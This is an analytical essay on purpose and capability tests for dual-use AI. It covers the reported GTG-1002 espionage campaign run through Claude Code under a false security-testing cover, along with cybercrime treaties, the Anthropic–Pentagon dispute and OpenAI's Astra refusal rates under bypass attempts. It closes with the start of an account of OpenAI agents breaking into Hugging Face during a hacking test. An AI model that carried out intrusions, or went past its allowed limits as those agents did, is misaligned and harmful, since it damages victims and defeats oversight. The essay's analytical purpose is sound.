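The owner of a nudification website has to advertise what it does to attract paying customers, but a spy who uses a commercial AI model has to hide his purpose from both his victims and the company that runs the model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that users it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had hidden their purpose while using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, for espionage. Anthropic prohibited this use, but the users got a good deal of work out of Claude Code before the company noticed.

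### What Anthropic reported

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and described them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they succeeded in "a handful" of cases.

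The attackers built software around Claude Code that could run most of an attack automatically. People chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

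The users presented their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic's detection systems flagged the sustained activity in mid-September 2025, and the company investigated for the next ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic is the only source for almost all of this. Its report doesn't name any victims, and it leaves out the network addresses and samples of the attackers' code that security companies often publish so that others can look for the same attackers. Outside security researchers complained about the missing detail, and some doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. The report also doesn't explain why Anthropic thinks the group was Chinese or what the state's sponsorship consisted of. In the announcement, Anthropic says "with high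 confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but gives no evidence. It may have had good reasons to withhold the evidence, since publishing it would have helped the attackers avoid leaving the same clues again.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic applies it to tactical work in the report and to the whole campaign in the announcement, and doesn't explain in either how it counted. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. An operator who spent six minutes on a job that took Claude two and a half hours would account for about 4% of the time, but the decision to attack would be entirely the operator's. Anthropic also corrected its announcement a day later, changing the number of requests Claude made at the peak from thousands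 per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

Other details are more credible because they don't make Claude look good. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Who chose the targets matters more here than exactly how much of the work Claude did. According to Anthropic, people chose them and also approved the break-ins, so this case is much simpler than an attack that no user ordered.

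### Three purposes and the evidence for each

Anthropic made Claude Code to sell to programmers, and its terms of use forbid customers from breaking into computers without permission. The users wanted to steal secrets. If Anthropic is right about who backed them, a government presumably wanted those secrets too.

The developer's purpose is the easiest to prove. An adjudicator could read the product documents and terms of use, and check whether Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work. The terms alone would not prove much, because nearly every company forbids its customers to commit crimes. Anthropic banned the accounts after it found them and warned the victims, which is better evidence because a company that welcomed such customers would probably not have done so.

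The users' purpose would take more work to establish, because they gave a false one in their messages. An investigator can check that claim by asking the 30 organisations whether they had hired anyone, since a genuine tester has permission from the network's owner, usually in a written contract. Anthropic would find this much harder to check during a conversation, although it could demand proof of permission before allowing the riskiest work, much as it already vets biologists.

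The rest of the record also contradicts the cover story. A security tester has little reason to rank a client's data by its value to a spy, or to pass access on to other teams, as Anthropic thinks these users did. Claude also wrote detailed notes on each stage of the campaign, listing the passwords and data it had collected. Those notes passed through the servers of Anthropic, which later investigated the attackers. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have had a copy.

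Account records and infrastructure are more useful for identifying people than for proving what they wanted. Even so, a payment card or network address may lead to a stolen identity or a rented server in a third country instead of a person. An adjudicator could therefore be quite sure that the users were spying without knowing who they were. In van Anraat's trial, by contrast, it was clear that he had sold the thiodiglycol, but the judges had to work out what he knew.

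The state's purpose is the hardest to prove. The hackers' working hours, their targets and their use of servers from earlier operations can all point to a particular government, but other hackers can imitate these signs. A written order, a contract or a payroll record would be far stronger evidence. A developer is unlikely to see any of these, and an intelligence agency that has one may refuse to show it to a court.

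### When a hacker's act becomes a state's act

Even with good evidence about the users, a court would need a rule to decide when their conduct counts as the state's. The usual source is a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. International courts often rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

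Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state. If the members of GTG-1002 were officers of an intelligence ministry, a claimant would not have to prove that the state ordered each break-in. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when its officials disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. If a ministry tells an officer to spy on a bank and he uses the same tools to shut down a chemical plant, the state may be responsible for the shutdown, even though nobody else in the ministry wanted it.

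Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The case is fairly simple if the ministry orders a contractor to break into a named agency. Without a specific order, it is much harder to decide how much control is enough. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but found that general dependence and support were not enough to make it responsible for the contras' acts, which the court attributed to it only in certain instances where it had taken part and given directions.

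A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser standard in the *Tadić* case, asking whether the Yugoslav authorities had "overall control" of an armed group. This meant helping to plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying and equipping it. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was answering a slightly different question, because it was judging an individual's guilt and deciding which laws of war applied.

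Anthropic's term, "state-sponsored", does not correspond to any of these tests. A sponsor might pay the hackers' salaries and give them a list of targets, which would probably satisfy Article 8. Or it might only pay them and buy whatever they bring back. That arrangement fails the standard the court applied to Nicaragua, and it would probably fail the looser one too, because the state would not be planning or supervising anything.

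Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards if it "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. The best-known example is the US embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in November 1979. Iran's leaders publicly endorsed the occupation, and the International Court of Justice held that this had turned it into an act of the state. The rule is of little use against espionage, because governments almost never claim credit for it, and a ministry that quietly buys stolen data has not acknowledged the theft.

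These articles attribute conduct and leave it to other rules whether purpose matters. When a treaty contains a purpose test, attribution affects whose purpose a court should examine. A state can form a purpose only through the people who act for it, so its officials' purposes are the best evidence of its own. If a ministry hires a contractor to obtain a rival's secrets and the contractor wants only his fee, the state's purpose is found in the ministry's instructions, and the contractor's motive is irrelevant.

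The second part of Article 2 is also difficult to apply to espionage, because no general treaty bans peacetime spying and states disagree about whether copying data from a foreign computer violates sovereignty. Sabotage is much more clearly unlawful. But a spy and a saboteur may need the same access to a chemical company's network, and the company can't tell which one it is dealing with until the intruder uses that access.

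### When one state helps another

Anthropic's sale of Claude subscriptions does not make the US government responsible for what the customers do. Anthropic is a private company, and Article 16, the general rule on complicity, covers only states that help other states. That rule would matter if a government ran its own AI laboratory and supplied a coding model to an ally.

Suppose the ally used the model to disable hospital computers in a third country. Under Article 16, the supplying government is responsible if it helped "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the attack would also have been unlawful if that government had carried it out. According to the Commission's commentary, the help should contribute significantly to the attack but doesn't have to be indispensable. It is doubtful, according to Just Security, that help counts if it merely frees up the recipient's resources for violations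 elsewhere. On this view, using the model to handle payroll so that the ally's programmers have more time for hacking would be too remote, but using it to write the attack code would not. Because the ally may use the same model for both, knowing that the ally had a copy would not be enough to make the supplier responsible.

Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough. The article mentions only knowledge, but the International Law Commission writes in its commentary that when aid facilitates human rights abuses, one must examine whether the helper "was aware of and intended to facilitate" the wrongful conduct. The dispute over individual accomplices at the International Criminal Court is the reverse, because the treaty refers to purpose and some judges have tried to require less.

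There are decent arguments for and against requiring intent. In a United Nations record of the Commission's drafting debates, one member objected that intent is very difficult to establish, particularly for minor offences. He thought it should make a state's responsibility more serious without being a condition of it. On the other hand, states constantly give each other money, equipment and software, and few would continue if they had to answer for every misuse they might have suspected. The commentary therefore starts from the position that a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the aid will be misused.

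According to Just Security, Moynihan argues in *Aiding and Assisting* (2016), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, that the difference between knowledge and intent is more apparent than real. The two are close if intent includes acting while knowing that a result is practically certain, as it does in many legal systems. If the ally had announced which hospitals it would attack, the supplier could hardly escape responsibility by saying that it had only wanted to maintain good relations.

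The dispute matters more when the supplier is less certain. For example, the ally might have attacked two hospitals the year before and now be asking for the model "for network maintenance". Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, places such mental states on a continuum of culpability, which seems more realistic than a choice between two words. A supplier who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking is more culpable than one who has been fooled, though neither knows as much as a supplier who has seen the plan.

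### What the cybercrime treaties ban

State responsibility usually becomes an issue after an attack, but cybercrime treaties also require governments to punish people who make or supply hacking tools, even if nobody has used them. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints the older treaty, the 2001 Budapest Convention, with its drafters' explanations.

Article 6 covers producing, selling, importing or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose" of breaking into computers, intercepting or damaging data, or seriously disrupting a system. The person must also intend someone to use the tool for one of these offences. Possessing the tool with that intent is also an offence, although governments can opt out of much of the article.

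A prosecutor has to prove both the tool's purpose and the person's. A researcher who writes a virus to test his own laboratory's defences may well have made a tool that meets the first requirement, but he lacks criminal intent. A man who sells an ordinary text editor, hoping that criminals will use it to write better viruses, has criminal intent, but the editor doesn't meet the first requirement.

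The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise between two simpler rules, and they expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. One rule would have limited the offence to tools designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but they thought this would be almost impossible to prove, since a defendant would only have to think of one lawful use. The other would have covered every tool, including legally produced ones, and relied entirely on the defendant's intent. They also specified that the tool must be "objectively" designed or adapted for crime, so a court has to examine the program and not just its maker's intentions.

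Article 6 takes almost the opposite approach to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers every toxic chemical and then exempts permitted purposes. Under Article 6, a general tool starts outside the ban, and a prosecutor has to show that the ban applies. Physical evidence still helps. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that the number of items someone possesses bears directly on criminal intent. A weapons inspector might likewise learn something from the number of shells.

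A separate rule covers passwords and access codes, which need not have been designed primarily for crime. This makes sense because a stolen password is identical to the one its owner uses. The passwords that Claude collected for GTG-1002 would easily fit this provision, and the prosecutor would only need to prove what the operators intended to do with them.

The United Nations adopted a very similar rule. Article 11 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) keeps the phrase "designed or adapted primarily" and the requirement of criminal intent. It adds "obtaining" to the list of acts and electronic signatures to the list of access data. Both treaties exclude tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system, which is the purpose GTG-1002 falsely claimed.

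### Is a coding model "primarily" for hacking?

Claude Code is not designed or adapted primarily for hacking, on any natural reading. Anthropic designed it for writing software, and attacks on 30 targets are a tiny part of what its customers do with it. If a coding tool had a million users, and a thousand hackers among them accounted for 60% of its activity, it would be used primarily for hacking even though nobody had designed it for that. That use would not be enough by itself, because the treaties refer to design and adaptation. But if the company noticed what the hackers wanted and began adding features for them, a prosecutor could argue that it had adapted the tool for hacking.

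The attackers' own software is a better candidate. According to Anthropic, they relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, and their custom work mainly connected those tools to Claude. Each part had a lawful purpose, but the software is more like the artillery shell than the chlorine inside it, because someone had combined the parts to break into organisations' networks without their consent.

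The comparison is imperfect because security companies want software that can attack a network automatically, whereas waterworks have no use for gas shells. If an investigator found GTG-1002's program on a laptop with no target list, its code might look much like that of a commercial security-testing product. The word "primarily" would then be little help, and the investigator would need messages, payment records or a list of victims to show what the program was for.

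A prosecutor might not need the tool offence, however, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime under Article 2 of the Budapest Convention whether or not the hacker used a banned tool. The rule on tools matters mainly for people who supply hackers but take no part in the attacks. Suppose a man trains an open-weight coding model to stop refusing illegal requests and sells it on a criminal forum as a tool for breaking into computers. He has adapted the model for crime, and his advertisement is good evidence of his intent. If he sells the same model as an "uncensored programming assistant", a prosecutor may have trouble proving either point.

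The other rules in the Budapest Convention are also hard to apply to a developer such as Anthropic. Article 11 requires an accomplice to intend that the offence be committed. Under Article 12, a company can be liable if poor supervision by its managers let someone acting under its authority commit an offence for its benefit. But a customer who lies to a company and breaks its terms is not acting under its authority.

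Article 6 does not make a developer's legal position depend on its safeguards. A company that releases a general coding model with no safeguards against use by hackers has not designed it primarily for crime, even if criminal use is entirely foreseeable. The EU's ban on intimate and child-abuse imagery covers careless providers of image generators, but the cybercrime treaties have no equivalent rule.

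### A model at OpenAI's Critical level

The word "primarily" could become even harder to apply as general models get better at hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

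"Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

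This is a capability test, and OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities. The model scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether it can develop attacks from known flaws. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments by experts, it found ways to break out of a well-protected browser and to take full control of an operating system.

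None of this shows that OpenAI designed Astra primarily for crime. The finding is about what the model can do, and defenders also need to find flaws before they can repair them. The Critical label therefore doesn't bring Astra within Article 6, nor would the article cover a model ten times better at hacking if its developer had made it for general use. The drafters chose this result for dual-use tools, although it is odd that a rule on hacking tools covers a crude password stealer but not a model that may be among the best in the world at hacking. A treaty that banned dual-use tools by capability would take them away from defenders too.

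OpenAI separates the two groups by controlling access. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. These customers get the version most useful for hacking because their purpose is lawful. OpenAI has to judge that purpose before the work begins, with much less evidence than Anthropic had after its ten-day investigation.

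OpenAI relies on refusals and monitoring for everyone else. In its tests of deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. This isn't a prediction of what would happen in practice, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses automated filters and watches riskier accounts more closely. But repeated attempts can raise the chance of success, so the company needs to look at a user's behaviour over time as well as at single requests.

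A more capable model may also leave less evidence of its user's purpose. GTG-1002's operators kept returning to approve break-ins and choose what to steal, and each approval contradicted their claim to be testing security. If a model needed only a general goal, its user could type one sentence and give no further instructions. "Read this ministry's email" would be enough evidence for a prosecutor, but if the sentence were "Test this network's security", an investigator would have to ask the network's owner whether anyone had given permission.

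## A military customer and its supplier: the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In late 2025 the US Defense Department, a Claude customer, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for anything lawful. Unlike the spies who gave Anthropic a false purpose when they used Claude Code that year, the department wanted a contract under which it would not have to state its purpose at all. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The department then blacklisted the company under two statutes, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it was allowed to.

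### What the department could already do with Claude

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies signed contracts of the same size.

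Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Even so, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

However, the policy was only a promise, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic therefore knew much more about how GTG-1002's hackers used Claude than about how the US military used it.

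Some of that military use was close to the fighting. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses. An article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

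### From a negotiation to a blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the district court, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

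Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model might remove the first objection but would leave most of the second, because it would also be better at surveillance.

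Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These measures would treat Claude as either too risky to buy or too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

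The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

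By 1 May the department had arranged to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. OpenAI had announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo that the district court describes, but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Hegseth's January policy suggests that these companies accepted "any lawful use", though their agreements could also include technical safeguards.

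### Two statutes and two rulings

One of the two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10, sets a purpose test for suppliers. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the section 3252 designation on 27 August 2026. She read the statute as directed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The department had justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it, and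 that the department tests each new model first. The department dropped Michael's claim and argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government, violating the First Amendment. The department's lawyers also conceded that no statute had allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

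The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It found enough evidence in Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms.

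Lin had concluded much less from what seem to be the same two incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection.

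The majority also relied on Anthropic's control over training. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Lin had described a different process, in which Anthropic must train a complete replacement and the department can test it before use.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, so it was enough that Claude could be a risk. As Steptoe points out, the court did not dispute that section 3252 requires such a motive or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malice under both statutes.

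Anthropic therefore passed a purpose test and failed something close to a capability test on largely the same facts. The majority's approach would be hard to limit to Anthropic, because every developer trains its own models and any model might refuse a request at a bad moment. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the court has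 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

### Who should decide the lawful uses

The government bases its argument on democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could exclude the lawful uses it disliked, the army's options would depend on company policies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also objects on practical grounds that an important AI supplier creates uncertainty in operations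 when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Michael's account of the negotiations gives that objection some support. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either exclusion. An officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company's answer. However, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and an offer to consider exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban.

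AI models also differ from most other military supplies because a developer can train a model to refuse. A lorry manufacturer may write a restriction into its contract, but the lorry will still go wherever the driver takes it. In court, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's moral and policy judgements. It had no evidence that Anthropic planned to do so, but the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control show that training can unintentionally block legitimate work.

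Anthropic answers that declining to sell something is different from commanding troops. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also presented the exclusions as based on a developer's knowledge of how its models fail. An aircraft maker can likewise specify a maximum load without trying to run the air force. This argument is good for autonomous weapons, where reliability was the main issue, but weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic was largely making a moral and political judgement. An elected government has a better claim to make such judgements for the country, although a company may still refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong.

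According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either excluded use. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but said only that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the department changed its mind, an "any lawful use" clause would let it use Claude in such weapons without asking Anthropic again, unless a law forbade it.

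Under both positions, a government can insist on open terms, a company can reject them, and the two can part ways. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business. The serious disagreement is about what the government may do to a company that declines. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who argued that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

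The government can reply that not buying from Anthropic wouldn't be enough, because a weapons manufacturer might build on Claude and bring Anthropic's restrictions into the department's supply chain. Michael made this argument on CNBC on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of the interview coverage. He claimed that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two exclusions in the court record. The worry about subcontractors is reasonable, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with it, and Michael's memo had not mentioned it.

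### What a contract reveals about purpose

A contract can set what a general-purpose model may be used for in three ways. It can fix the purpose, for instance by licensing the model only for translating captured documents. It can leave the purpose open, as an "any lawful use" clause does. Or it can divide the decision, as Anthropic's terms did, by letting the customer choose any use except a few the supplier excluded.

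A contract that fixes the model's purpose is the most useful kind for an outside inspector, who can compare its wording with what soldiers do. If the licence covers only translation and soldiers are using the model to rank targets, that use is outside the licence. But a military customer has good reason to dislike such a contract, since it would have to renegotiate for each new use of software it had already bought.

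An inspector could not learn from an open licence how the department meant to use the model, because the wording would be the same for payroll, translation or choosing bombing targets. A chemical weapons inspector who got such a vague answer could still count the drums of chemicals. With a model there is nothing to count, so the contract would have been one of the few pieces of evidence available.

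The word "lawful" also leaves the customer with a good deal of control, because the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. If the operation is secret, outsiders may never see their advice.

A divided contract does provide some information, since it records what the customer has promised not to do, but somebody still has to interpret it. Suppose a model proposes 80 targets an hour and one officer approves each of them, which gives her 45 seconds per target. The department could say that a human makes every decision, and Anthropic could say that the system is effectively autonomous. The contract would need a definition of autonomy or a procedure for settling the disagreement, preferably before any fighting starts.

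Even then, Anthropic would be unlikely to learn about the 80 targets, because it can't see the prompts. The terms might give it a right to complain about a breach it can't detect. The evidence for a purpose test on military use has to come from the customer's orders, training manuals and logs. Armed forces are state organs, so the relevant purpose is the state's, and attribution needs no argument.

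### Article 36 and a model that changes jobs

International law already requires many states to examine that purpose themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare that a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Defense Department has its own policy of reviewing new weapons.

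Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, because a soldier can misuse almost anything. He could shoot a prisoner with an ordinary rifle, but that does not make the rifle an unlawful weapon. Reviewers should reject a weapon that can only be used as planned by firing it blindly into a city.

The state's expectation is the one that counts. This is sensible for software that began as a civilian product, since its developer may have had no military use in mind, as The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) observes. It also means that a state with an "any lawful use" licence can't rely on the licence to describe the expected use. Applying the licence requires already knowing which uses are lawful, and for a weapon, the review is supposed to determine that.

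An army might buy a language model in March to summarise reports and draft letters. The model probably wouldn't need an Article 36 review, any more than a word processor would. In July an intelligence officer might paste in descriptions of 40 sites and ask which to strike first. The army would not have bought anything new, changed the contract or altered the weights, but it would now be using the model to help select targets.

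One officer's experiment does not establish a normal use, and her commander may forbid it. If he tells her colleagues to use the model as she did, or knowingly lets them, the army has adopted the model for targeting. The review is due earlier, when the army first plans to rely on the model's answers in real operations. Article 36 covers adoption as well as acquisition, so the army must still do the review even though it completed the purchase in March. The EU AI Act treats a customer's change of purpose similarly.

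The new use needs its own review because an error rate that is harmless in an office can be disastrous in a war. Suppose the model searches descriptions of 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. If it correctly identifies 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 1% of the others, its list will contain 90 military buildings and 99 civilian ones. The list would save a clerk a great deal of time in choosing which files to read first, but an officer who used it as a target list would be targeting more civilian buildings than military ones.

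The army should also review the system again after any later change that could alter the reviewers' earlier answer about lawful use. Replacing the model is one such change, because the new version may make different mistakes. Other examples are removing a step in which a person checks the answers, or moving the system from an empty desert, where nearly every vehicle is military, to a crowded town. A minor change to the letter-drafting function would not require a new review.

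Article 36 is a weak check on states, however, because each state conducts its own reviews and has no duty to publish them. An outsider may not know that the model, once used for letters, is now used for targeting, let alone whether anyone reviewed the change.

### Weaponisation by intent or capability

The army in this example might avoid a review by arguing that a language model is not a weapon or a means of warfare. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a definition that would make this harder. They object to American policies that judge an AI system's danger by the computing power used to train it. Ukraine's military runs models on modest hardware with only millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was built for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied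 destroyers. An inspector would learn a lot about a computer owner's purpose from finding that dataset, but very little from finding a copy of Claude.

Under their definition, AI weaponisation means "the intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to do any of three things. It can cause physical, digital or psychological harm, create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially help someone achieve such effects. Gupta and Reddie call this an intent-and-capability definition, but because of the word "or", either one is enough. They reason that intent is difficult to prove and that waiting for it would not prevent harm. Requiring both would give quite different results:

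| Example | Hostile intent | Immediate capability | Weaponised under "or" | Weaponised under "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoner uses a chatbot too weak to help him | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| A spy uses a model that finds unknown software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital uses the same model to repair its network | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An office uses a weak chatbot to write letters | No | No | No | No |

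Gupta and Reddie say that intent separates a terrorist from a toxicology researcher, but the capability half of the test would still cover the researcher's model if it could design nerve agents. They would exclude a large model with benign uses if there were no credible way to misuse it. That exclusion probably would not cover a model such as OpenAI's Astra, which found previously unknown flaws during testing.

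They do set a limit on capability. A crop-monitoring model is not weaponised if someone would have to retrain it substantially before it could recognise military targets. The drug-discovery model of 2022 would probably count as weaponised, because its owners only had to reverse a setting. A pharmaceutical company could then own a weaponised system without having done anything hostile.

The phrase "asymmetric advantage" makes the definition broader still. Gupta and Reddie apply the phrase to intelligence analysis and logistics, so Claude Gov could have counted as weaponised well before anyone asked it to select a target. The definition would be a poor basis for a ban, because armies may lawfully own weapons and it has no equivalent of the chemical weapons treaty's list of permitted purposes. Gupta and Reddie mainly want it to guide export controls and disclosure rules, with regular tests of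 what systems can do. A broad definition does less harm in that role. They acknowledge that developers may tailor their systems to the tests.

The definition would work better if its two halves had different consequences. Dangerous capability could trigger testing and safeguards, while punishment would also require a hostile purpose. The hospital could then keep its model without counting as a weapons owner. The army would have to test its office assistant for dangerous capabilities when buying it, then complete a legal review before using it to choose targets.

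## Agents that attacked without being told to: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had ordered them to. The agents were copies of a model that work through long tasks alone by running commands and reading the results. They were taking a hacking test, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems because they expected it to help them pass. This differs from an army's use of an AI model, where somebody in the army has any secret plans for the model and an investigator with enough access could find them in an order or a memo.

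### What OpenAI asked for

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. One was OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. It describes what the three found during six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other.

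The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to turn into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and claimed that any other approach would fail. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking so that it could choose suitable safeguards, and it had switched some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

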